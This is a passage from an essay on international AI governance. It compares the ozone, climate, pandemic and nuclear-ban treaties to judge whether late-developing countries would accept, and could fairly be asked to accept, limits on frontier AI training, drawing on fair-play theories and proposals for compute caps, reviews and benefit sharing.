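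In May 2026, Vanuatu asked the General Assembly to endorse the court's opinion. The resolution passed by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026). India abstained. According to The Wire's *India abstains on Vanuatu-led UN climate resolution*, it objected that the text never mentioned climate finance and could turn a non-binding opinion into obligations that developing countries had not agreed to. India's delegate said the country had not voted no because of its "deep sympathies" with the islands. To widen support, the sponsors had already dropped a register of climate damage, which would have recorded evidence and claims.

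The cost of prevention explains this split better than exposure alone. Vanuatu and India both stand to lose heavily from climate change, but only India would have to give up much to prevent it. In the grid of vulnerability and cost, Vanuatu is a pusher on climate and India an intermediate. The oil producers also fit the pattern, since Saudi Arabia voted against the resolution and Nigeria and Qatar abstained. Liberia is an exception, because it voted no despite being a poor coastal country with no oil industry to defend. The United States had lobbied hard against the resolution, which may have swayed some votes.

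India joined the Paris Agreement, which let India set its own targets. Its exposure to climate change was enough for it to accept a limit on those terms.

### Ozone: a delay, a fund and a trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts reaches the ground.

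Developing countries shared this danger, but not equally. Ozone loss is worst near the poles and slight over the tropics, and skin cancer is mainly a disease of light-skinned people. The United States was so exposed that a government analysis put the benefits of cutting CFCs at dozens of times the cost, even if no other country acted. China and India were less exposed. They also had more to lose from cutting CFCs, because most of their people did not yet own a refrigerator and CFCs were the cheap way to make one.

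The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years before starting. But China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's population, stayed out because they wanted money and technology as well as the delay.

They got a commitment to both in London in 1990, when the members tightened the treaty to a full phaseout and set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching. The fund began with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

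The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They later restricted products containing CFCs. A country outside the treaty would have struggled to buy the chemicals or to sell refrigerators that used them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms worked together. Suppose replacing its CFCs would cost a country $100 million, and its own cuts would bring its people only $5 million in benefits, because the ozone layer depends on what everyone emits. The country would refuse. If it could wait ten years, the cost would fall to $51 million in today's terms, at a discount rate of 7 percent. If the fund paid two-thirds of that, the country would still pay $17 million for a $5 million benefit. But if staying out cost it $20 million in lost trade, joining would be the better choice. Scott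 Barrett, the economist who classified public goods by how countries' efforts combine, thinks the trade measures were essential to the treaty's success.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

They used the same method in 2016, when the Kigali Amendment extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and are safe for ozone but warm the climate. Rich countries began cutting HFCs in 2019. Most developing countries had to freeze HFC use in 2024, but India, Pakistan and several hot, oil-rich states negotiated a delay until 2028. The fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, and world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali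 Amendment* (2026).

Donors do not always pay what experts say the work needs. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that, before the members met in Kigali in November 2026, an expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029. The members settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but it is between 41 and 57 percent of the panel's estimate, so a developing country that accepts a limit in return for future payments takes a real risk that they will fall short.

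Ozone is the best evidence among the four cases that developing countries will accept a costly limit on a technology, but it is weak evidence that their own exposure leads them to do so. China and India knew about the ozone hole in 1987 but did not join the Montreal Protocol until there was a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance.

### Influenza: samples in return for vaccines

H5N1 is a bird flu that kills about half of the people known to have caught it. By early 2007 more people had died of it in Indonesia than in any other country. For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza samples free to a network run by WHO, which passed them on to researchers and vaccine companies. Then Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesians would have had to buy it at a price few could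 afford, and rich countries had first claim on the limited supply, so Indonesia stopped sending samples.

This dispute was about a duty to share virus samples, not a limit on a technology, but it also tests whether shared exposure is enough to secure cooperation. Everyone was exposed to the risk of an H5N1 pandemic, and Indonesians were exposed first. If shared exposure were enough, Indonesia should have been the most eager to share. Instead, it withheld its samples, reasoning that they were the one thing rich countries needed from it. This made the world less safe, including for Indonesians, who would have benefited from an early warning that the virus was changing.

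The 2009 influenza pandemic, caused by a different virus, proved Supari right about supply, because rich countries had advance contracts for most of the vaccine. In May 2011, after four years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential, and the companies that use the network pay about $28 million a year, half its running costs. Vaccine makers that receive samples also sign contracts in advance, in which they can promise, for example, to donate at least 10 percent of their pandemic vaccine to WHO as they produce it.

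The framework covers only influenza, so it did not help poorer countries during COVID-19, when they waited months longer than rich ones for vaccines. That experience led to the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's members adopted on May 20, 2025. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part. The agreement sets a target for participating companies to make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produce them, and to donate at least half of that share.

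Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, the question Indonesia raised in 2007. They missed their original deadline of May 2026. They now aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After two weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

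Many of the remaining disputes are about details that decide who controls the system. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how, in September, delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system would cover, which laboratories and genetic databases would take part, and whom an advisory group would report to. The databases matter because companies can now design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence, as Moderna did for COVID-19 without waiting for a sample of the virus. A country that shares a sequence openly gives away most of what Indonesia had to bargain with.

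COVID-19 made the common danger obvious, yet WHO's members still took more than three years to adopt the pandemic agreement and have spent another 18 months on its annex. Although they agree that a pandemic would threaten everyone, they disagree about what a country should get in return for helping to stop one.

### Nuclear weapons: the exposed countries make the argument

Most of the countries that argued from shared exposure to nuclear weapons did not have the weapons themselves. They made the argument at three conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, held in Oslo in March 2013, in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, and in Vienna in December 2014. Attendance grew from 127 states to 158.

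Doctors, climate scientists and relief workers presented evidence that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting, and that no government or aid agency could cope with even one nuclear explosion in a city. The states without nuclear weapons concluded that decisions about these weapons concerned everyone who might starve or fall ill because of them. Austria then pledged to work for a ban, and 127 states eventually supported the pledge.

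The five recognized nuclear powers stayed away from the first two conferences, and only two of them, the United States and Britain, came to Vienna. They mainly replied that deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation, has prevented wars between great powers, which would also have harmed people everywhere. In effect, they accepted the reach premise and denied the effect premise. They added that a ban would not make anyone safer if only willing states obeyed it.

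In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It came into force in January 2021 and forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes five nuclear powers, it applies the same rules to every member. It has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together more than half the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

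None of the nine states with nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. India and Pakistan attended all three conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons that led to it, and a nuclear war between them would kill more people in their own countries than anywhere else, but both governments believe the weapons protect them from each other. Countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, such as Japan and the members of NATO, have also stayed out. Most of the countries that joined gave up very little, because they had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons.

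Members of the nuclear ban treaty held its first review conference in New York from November 30 to December 4, 2026. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that they declared nuclear weapons a threat to "the security of every state" and called deterrence a fallacy. They also agreed on a system to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired that February, and the world still had more than 12,000 warheads.

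Supporters of the ban expect it to work slowly, by making the weapons shameful and by persuading banks and pension funds not to invest in their makers. That may yet happen, but after almost six years in force, the treaty has not led any government to dismantle a warhead.

### The four cases side by side

| Danger | Developing countries' exposure | Cost of limits to them | What they demanded | What they accepted |
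|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Extreme for small islands, high for India | Low for islands, high for India | Islands: a 1.5°C limit and compensation. India: room to grow and finance | A goal of 1.5°C if possible, with targets that each country sets for itself |
| Ozone loss | Lower than in rich countries | Moderate, and high for China and India | Time, money and technology | A full phaseout after ten years' delay, with a fund and a trade ban on outsiders |
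| Pandemics | High, with late access to vaccines | Loss of bargaining power over samples | A share of the vaccines | The 2011 influenza framework and the 2025 agreement, whose annex is unfinished |
| Nuclear weapons | High, through famine and fallout | Very low, except for India and Pakistan | A ban for everyone | A ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined |

Four cases are too few to isolate a cause, and each has its own history. CFCs, for instance, were easier to give up than coal because chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell. But in all four, the developing countries that would lose most from a rule either bargained over its terms or refused it, however exposed they were to the danger.

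### Where AI differs

Governments agree much less about the danger from AI than about the other four dangers. By the time they negotiated over those, they had a measured hole in the ozone layer, deaths from H5N1, decades of temperature records and the survivors of Hiroshima. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Governments can agree on a treaty without complete proof. They signed the Montreal Protocol just before scientists confirmed what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, but they already had measurements showing the ozone thinning and a chemical theory that predicted it. The warnings about loss of control over AI rest on laboratory tests, a few contained incidents and a chain of reasoning whose later steps experts dispute.

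Compliance would also be harder to check. Scientists can measure banned gases in the air. For one potent HFC, they have found a gap between the emissions countries report and the amount in the atmosphere, and the Montreal Protocol's members have asked scientists to analyze it further. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to look for chips and electricity use, and they could miss small projects.

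The possible gains from AI are much larger than those from CFCs, and superintelligence has no close substitute. A factory that gave up CFCs could still make refrigerators, but a country that gave up superintelligence would keep only today's AI and lose any cures or growth that a stronger system alone could bring. This makes compensation expensive. If India asked for 1 percent of its national income a year, that would be about $40 billion, more than 170 times what the ozone fund will have each year for all developing countries together.

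Paying poorer countries in access to AI models would cost less than paying them in cash, because once a company has trained a model, it can let a clinic in Malawi use it for little more than the cost of the computing. Following the influenza framework, companies could make the promise of access credible by signing contracts in advance that reserve a fixed share of their computing capacity for poorer countries. But access would do little for an Indian company that wanted to build its own models, and the provider could withdraw access in a dispute. India might find a fund or a stake in the AI companies more acceptable, though either would cost the leaders more.

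Few countries can build frontier AI, which reduces everyone else's bargaining power. China and India could have undone the Montreal Protocol by making hundreds of millions of refrigerators with CFCs, so rich countries had to pay attention to them. Indonesia could withhold virus samples. Most late-developing countries have nothing comparable to withhold from AI companies, except data center sites, some minerals and their votes at the United Nations. In this respect they resemble states without nuclear weapons. Their bargaining position would improve if cheaper training let them build dangerous systems, but that would also make the world more dangerous.

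Because chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few countries, they could easily apply an ozone-style trade measure by denying chips to any country that stayed out of an AI agreement. This might be harder to defend than the ozone measure, however. The Montreal Protocol made rich countries cut first, paid the others to follow, and threatened trade restrictions only against countries that refused to join. A chip ban that bound latecomers while the leaders kept using their strongest models would include the threat, but not the early cuts by rich countries or the payments to others.

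### What exposure achieved without payments or equal rules

Exposure influenced policy most when the exposed country was also the one that had to act. The United States backed strong limits on CFCs largely because ozone loss threatened Americans. By contrast, Vanuatu's exposure to climate change has not led India or the United States to close a coal plant, and the danger that nuclear war would cause famine in Africa has not led Russia to give up its missiles. If the same holds for AI, the danger to Malawians will probably not stop a company in California, though the danger to Americans might.

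Exposed countries with little to give up did achieve something without payments. The islands got the 1.5°C goal into a treaty and obtained a court opinion that people can use in lawsuits. States without nuclear weapons made a ban on those weapons international law for the countries that accept it. In both cases, developing countries led the effort and changed the standards that other countries are judged by. This counts against the idea that concern about global catastrophe is only something rich countries press on poor ones. It also suggests that an African or Pacific campaign for limits on frontier AI could realistically make racing diplomatically harder.

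Countries with more at stake needed better terms. China and India agreed to give up CFCs in return for time and money, and they faced a loss of trade if they refused. Indonesia's protest led to a system in which companies owe something in return for the virus samples they use. India's record on climate suggests that it would ask for similar terms before accepting a cap on AI training, and that it would sympathize but abstain if other countries appealed only to its exposure to AI catastrophe.

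The nuclear ban's equal rules attracted states that resented the privileges of the five recognized nuclear powers, without the need for a large fund. But the same rules made the ban harder for nuclear-armed states to accept, because they would have had to give up the most. Similarly, requiring the leaders to shut down their strongest existing models would make a frontier limit easier for latecomers to accept but harder for the United States and China. The ozone treaty avoided this problem by setting the same final limits for every country but different deadlines, with the leaders going first. No major proposal for a frontier limit has yet taken this approach.

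## Whether a shared interest makes a limit fair

China and India were bargaining when they refused the first terms of the Montreal Protocol, but they also objected that the terms were unfair. Rich countries had produced most of the CFCs and now wanted everyone to bear the cost of giving them up. Late-developing countries could make a similar complaint about limits on frontier AI, even if the first four premises of the shared-exposure reply are true. According to the fairness premise, this complaint is unjustified when a limit serves the country's own priorities.

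### How a rule can help people and still wrong them

The premise is false as a general claim, because people often wrong someone they have helped. Suppose ten families live in a building whose roof leaks because the family on the top floor installed a heavy hot tub. A repair costs $40,000 and will save each family $10,000 in damage. If the top-floor family gets the other nine to pay for it, each of them pays $4,444 and comes out $5,556 ahead. They are still right to feel cheated, because the cost is unfairly divided.

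Benefiting someone without their consent can also wrong them. A man who forges his sister's signature to enroll her in a pension plan has wronged her, even if the plan makes her richer.

A rule can also give people a permanently lower status. Suppose a tennis club that used to exclude people from the next neighborhood now admits them at half price, on condition that they never vote or join the committee. They are better off, but the club still treats them as inferiors.

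A frontier limit could do all of these things, and late-developing countries have reason to expect the last two. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how the European Union's rules spread to countries that had no part in writing them. Several sets of international AI principles are gaining influence without the involvement of most countries of the "Global Majority," the paper's term for the marginalized countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania.

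### Fair play and benefits nobody asked for

The principle of fair play is one theory of how people can owe something to a scheme they never agreed to. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated it in 1955. It holds that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls added conditions in 1964, which Simmons examines one by one in *Justification and Legitimacy*. The scheme must be just and benefit everyone in it, it must need nearly everyone's cooperation, and a person must have accepted its benefits, not merely received them.

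Applied to AI, the argument is that Malawians would be safer if American and Chinese companies stopped training larger models, so Malawi would owe similar restraint in return. Fair play could then explain why Malawi should limit itself too instead of free riding, even though doing so left it slightly worse off in the earlier game.

It may not matter that the scheme would work without Malawi. Simmons imagines a community that bans evening lawn watering to keep up the water pressure, although half the residents could water their lawns without lowering it. A resident who ignores the ban still takes unfair advantage of the others.

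Under Hart's principle, however, only people who have restricted themselves can demand restraint from others. Neither the United States nor China has capped frontier training, so for now neither can make that demand on grounds of fair play.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, rejected the principle altogether. He imagines that your neighbors find a public address system and take turns running it for a day each to entertain the neighborhood. You have sometimes enjoyed listening, but you would rather do without the broadcasts than give up a day. After 138 days, your turn comes. Nozick thinks you owe the others nothing, just as you would owe nothing to someone who threw a book into your house and then demanded payment. He thinks the thrower has even less of a claim if throwing books also benefits him, for example as exercise.

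The leaders in AI would be much like the man who throws books for exercise. If they held back, it would be mainly to protect their own people, and Malawi's safety would be a side effect.

Nozick adds that even someone who gains from a scheme may prefer a different one, and that cooperating would make the existing scheme harder to change. A government that wanted the United Nations to run a frontier limit could raise the same objection to a council of the United States and China.

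### Whether protection from extinction is different

In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Klosko (1987) replied that Nozick's examples concern things people can easily do without. Klosko imagines a small territory whose neighbors have announced that they will massacre its people. The residents organize compulsory military service, but one man would rather go about his business. Klosko argues that the man has a duty to serve even though he never agreed to the scheme, because nobody there can live an acceptable life without protection. In *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, Klosko (2020) gives three conditions for such a duty: the good must be worth the effort of providing it, it must be indispensable to everyone, and the scheme must divide its benefits and burdens fairly.

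Survival is indispensable if anything is. A frontier limit would only lower the chance of extinction, but most people accept a duty to pay for an army in peacetime, which also only lowers the chance of invasion.

Disagreement about the danger is a harder problem. The enemies in Klosko's example have declared their intentions, while forecasters disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. Klosko requires strong, reasonable grounds for thinking that people need the good, and benefits that obviously outweigh the burdens. In a country of 20 million people, about the size of Malawi, a limit that lowered the risk by two percentage points would save 400,000 lives in expectation, which seems enough. If it lowered the risk by only 0.04 points, it would save 8,000 in expectation, and a government could reasonably doubt that the benefits obviously outweighed the burdens.

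The scheme must also have a real chance of working. Klosko thinks the defenders of the Alamo, surrounded by a much larger Mexican army in 1836, could not oblige an unwilling man to fight beside them. Likewise, a country would have no duty of fair play to join a frontier limit that one of the great powers was ignoring, so the duty depends on the effect premise.

The duty of fair play also depends on fair terms. For Klosko, people have no such duty if a scheme divides its burdens and benefits unfairly, however badly they need what it provides. Defenders of the shared-exposure reply therefore can't use fair play to show that a limit is fair, because the duty arises only if the limit is already fair.

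Simmons suggests a more flexible rule, under which those who get a smaller share of the benefits owe a smaller share of the burdens. Even if the scheme were imperfect, Malawi could then owe something, such as refusing to host data centers for companies that want to escape the limit.

The enemies in Klosko's argument are also outsiders, while the countries most likely to propose a limit on frontier models are home to the companies that create the danger. A man who stops firing a gun in the street can't charge his neighbors for making them safer. Malawi might owe more to India than to the United States if India gave up plans for its own frontier models.

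*The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefits Proviso Mistake* (2016) goes further than Klosko, arguing that people can owe a share even if they gain nothing overall. If so, India might owe restraint even if a limit did it more harm than good. But that would be a moral demand on India, while the shared-exposure reply is supposed to appeal to India's own priorities.

### Mutual gain or protection for the poor

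In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach argued that a climate treaty need only leave every state better off in its own judgment. States will not sign otherwise, and a treaty also meant to correct past wrongs or global inequality might fail. Rich countries could help poor ones in other ways, such as aid.

This view has some force for AI. A fair treaty that the United States or China refuses to sign protects nobody, and if the danger is extinction, an unfair treaty may be much better for Malawi than no treaty.

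But if fairness required only mutual gain, the most vulnerable countries could get the worst terms. In the earlier game, the leaders' restraint was worth a quarter of a year's income to Malawi. A treaty that charged Malawi 24 percent of a year's income for that restraint would still leave it better off. A less vulnerable country could refuse such a charge, so the exposure that gives Malawi a reason to join also makes it easier to exploit.

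The comparison also takes the AI leaders' race as given. Someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber is better off than if the robber had fired, but the exchange is still unfair. The leaders are not threatening Malawi to get its money, but a bad deal looks attractive to Malawi only because of a danger they created. Posner and Weisbach offered their test mainly as a condition for a workable treaty, and it is more convincing in that role than as an account of justice.

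The philosopher Henry Shue argued in the 1990s that some terms are unfair even if everyone gains. A family in an emergency pawns its jewelry before it sells its blankets. Likewise, rich countries should not ask poor ones to sell their blankets so that the rich can keep their jewelry. In climate policy, this means cutting emissions from luxury cars before cutting emissions from the rice that poor farmers grow to eat.

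Training a frontier model is not a necessity in Shue's sense, and most late-developing countries could not do it. A model that helps a nurse recognize tuberculosis comes much closer to being one. Shue's principle therefore allows a cap on the largest training runs, but it counts against a cap that makes the nurse's model more expensive while people in rich countries keep using AI for advertising and games.

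The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this concern. It makes exceptions for safe AI with a specific use, such as self-driving cars, and a medical model would probably qualify. But a medium-sized training run would need the coalition's approval and could use only approved methods. A health ministry in Malawi might have to wait for permission from officials who had never seen its clinics. An automatic exemption for health and food would be closer to what Shue had in mind.

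### Three designs for a frontier limit

The simplest design is one cap for everyone, which would require the leaders to shut down existing models above it. This is the fairest design on paper, and the one under which the leaders would give up the most. But shutting down those models could take AI tutors from students in Nigeria and diagnostic help from clinics in Nairobi. The leaders would still keep their chips and engineers, so countries would not be equal.

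The draft treaty follows a second design, which caps new training runs but lets the leaders keep and use their existing models. Shared exposure is a good reason to support the cap, because new frontier models are the main danger and most of the companies that could train them are American or Chinese. But shared exposure does not justify letting the leaders keep all the profits from their existing models.

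The third design consists only of export controls. The leading country keeps training larger models but restricts the chips or models that other countries can buy. In the earlier game, this is Malawi's worst outcome, because the limit harms Malawi but removes almost none of the original risk.

Such controls have a long history. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* recounts how the Reagan administration debated for years whether to let India buy an American supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons program, but the Commerce Department eventually allowed the sale of a mid-powered machine.

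The article draws on three philosophers to argue that export controls on AI can be unjust. Aaron James holds that trade should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. Laura Valentini holds that powerful states must be able to justify coercion to the people it affects. Charles Beitz holds that countries whose economies depend on one another should share essential resources fairly. James's and Beitz's arguments are stronger if AI becomes as basic as electricity, which is likely but has not happened everywhere.

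The Cairo Review defends the controls on the grounds that a country with a lead of a few years has time to develop AI safely, while a closer race would push companies to cut corners. Such a lead could make Malawians safer too, but only if the leading country used it to work on safety. A late-developing country would want a binding promise that the leader will do so, which in practice means a limit on the leader.

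Shared exposure therefore supports restraining the leaders first, and other countries only as they come close to being able to build dangerous systems. Export controls can help enforce an agreement to do this, but shared exposure does little to justify them without one.

### Whether limits on computing power enforce underdevelopment

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) object to basing limits on computing power, as export controls and many frontier limits do. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the computing power used to train it. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on chips roughly a fourteenth as powerful as one of Nvidia's leading chips. Rules based on computing power would miss weapons that use such models.

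Gupta and Reddie also argue that the same rules amount to "enforced technological underdevelopment" in the Global South. Limits on computing power make it harder for local companies to start and leave them dependent on services from rich countries. Governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America can still import the surveillance tools that already threaten people there.

One answer is that a threshold at the frontier leaves most development untouched. A 2023 order by President Biden, which President Trump later revoked, applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 took. A company in Nairobi that builds a model to recognize crop diseases would need far fewer. Gupta and Reddie's evidence supports this answer. If small models on modest chips can do so much, a cap on the largest ones leaves local developers plenty of room.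 Their point about weapons also matters little for loss of control, which would probably require a far more capable general system.

The answer works less well for other rules. The January 2025 export rule set quotas on the advanced chips that many countries could buy, and people need chips to run models as well as to train them. The draft treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a hundredth of Biden's threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls by two-thirds each year. If the coalition lowered the cap at that rate, the cap would be about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations after five years. Training runs of that size would need no approval when the treaty began. By then, the charge of enforced underdevelopment would be much harder to dismiss.

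### Repairing a limit that favors the leaders

If the leaders keep their existing models, they could make the limit fairer by giving other countries a vote, regular reviews and a share of the benefits.

The case for a vote is partly practical. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) warn in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that generic global rules often miss local dangers. They cite a nuclear plant in the Philippines that cost more than $2 billion and never operated, which they blame on neglect of local risks.

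Scher and colleagues want few parties to control changes to their treaty so that it can adapt quickly. The council could keep that power for emergencies while a wider group of countries decided whether to tighten or renew the cap. The Montreal Protocol is a useful model because a vote to tighten its controls passes only if a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other members support it.

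The World Internet Conference proposes hearings, similar to the World Trade Organization's reviews of its members' trade policies, at which countries would decide by consensus. The hearings would let latecomers explain how a rule burdens them, but requiring consensus would also let one country block a needed change.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a stronger form of control, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI computing by withholding an operating license. If African states formed one of these blocs, they would have real power over companies in California. But the leaders would be reluctant to grant this power because a bloc could also use it in an unrelated dispute.

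Regular reviews would keep a temporary limit from becoming a permanent hierarchy. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a five-year cap on computing power, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice after an extraordinary event. This right would be more useful to a country able to build frontier AI than to Malawi.

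A review gives latecomers power only if the leaders need their votes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, so states without nuclear weapons had some leverage when it came up for renewal in 1995. They agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for promises about disarmament and a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have not fulfilled those promises. Latecomers to AI would do better to approve short extensions, checking before each one whether the leaders had kept their promises.

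Ending the limit would not erase the leaders' head start either. Finke warns that developers who expected a cap to expire could spend its last years preparing to expand. The companies with the most chips and money would be best placed to do so.

Shared benefits could make up for part of what latecomers lose. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three reasons to share, which are to help poorer countries grow, to help them develop and regulate AI for themselves, and to serve the interests of the leading states. Those states could share computing power and other resources, access to models, or money.

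Access to AI models would help most with lost development. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through a paid connection cost about $18 a month, which was about 9 percent of average monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia, though prices were falling quickly. Sharing computing power would do more for independence, but Dennis and colleagues warn that it could also help people build dangerous systems. Giving money carries less of this risk. For example, a global fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to poorer countries, so payments would grow with the companies' profits.

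The leaders might not keep their promises. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations' target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. A country that plans around shared benefits and then loses them can end up more dependent than before, and a donor can threaten to withdraw the benefits to get its way on something else. Shares that a fund already owns would be safer than promises. Payments from such a fund could be part of the bargain instead of charity, as with the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund.

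None of these repairs is enough alone. The tennis club's new members would still have a complaint if they got free rackets but no vote, and a different one if they could vote but had to pay for the older members' courts. An AI agreement that gave latecomers a vote, short terms and guaranteed payments would answer most of their fair objections to the leaders keeping their old models.

### Whether the proposers' motives matter

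Someone who sells smoke alarms may campaign for a law requiring them in every home. The motive is suspect, but the law is still good if it saves enough lives for its cost. Similarly, a frontier limit doesn't become harmful or unfair just because it would help Anthropic or the United States.

Self-interest not only weakens the proposers' testimony about the danger but also matters when a rule leaves them room for judgment, because they may use that discretion to benefit themselves. Gupta and Reddie describe how, in December 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell powerful AI chips to approved Chinese customers under a revenue-sharing arrangement. If the chips were too dangerous to sell, sharing the revenue would not make them safe. A late-developing country would have reason to want fixed rules and outside inspectors so that it did not have to trust whoever ran the limit.

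Self-interest can make a proposal more credible. Dennis and colleagues note that leading states may share AI to gain customers and allies. They are more likely to keep a promise to share if it serves those interests than if it depends on generosity, at least while they still need the customers and allies.

What proposers would give up is usually better evidence of their motives than what they say. Scher and colleagues would accept losing the American lead, while Amodei promised that pacing would preserve it. A company could show good faith by supporting a cap that blocked its own next model.
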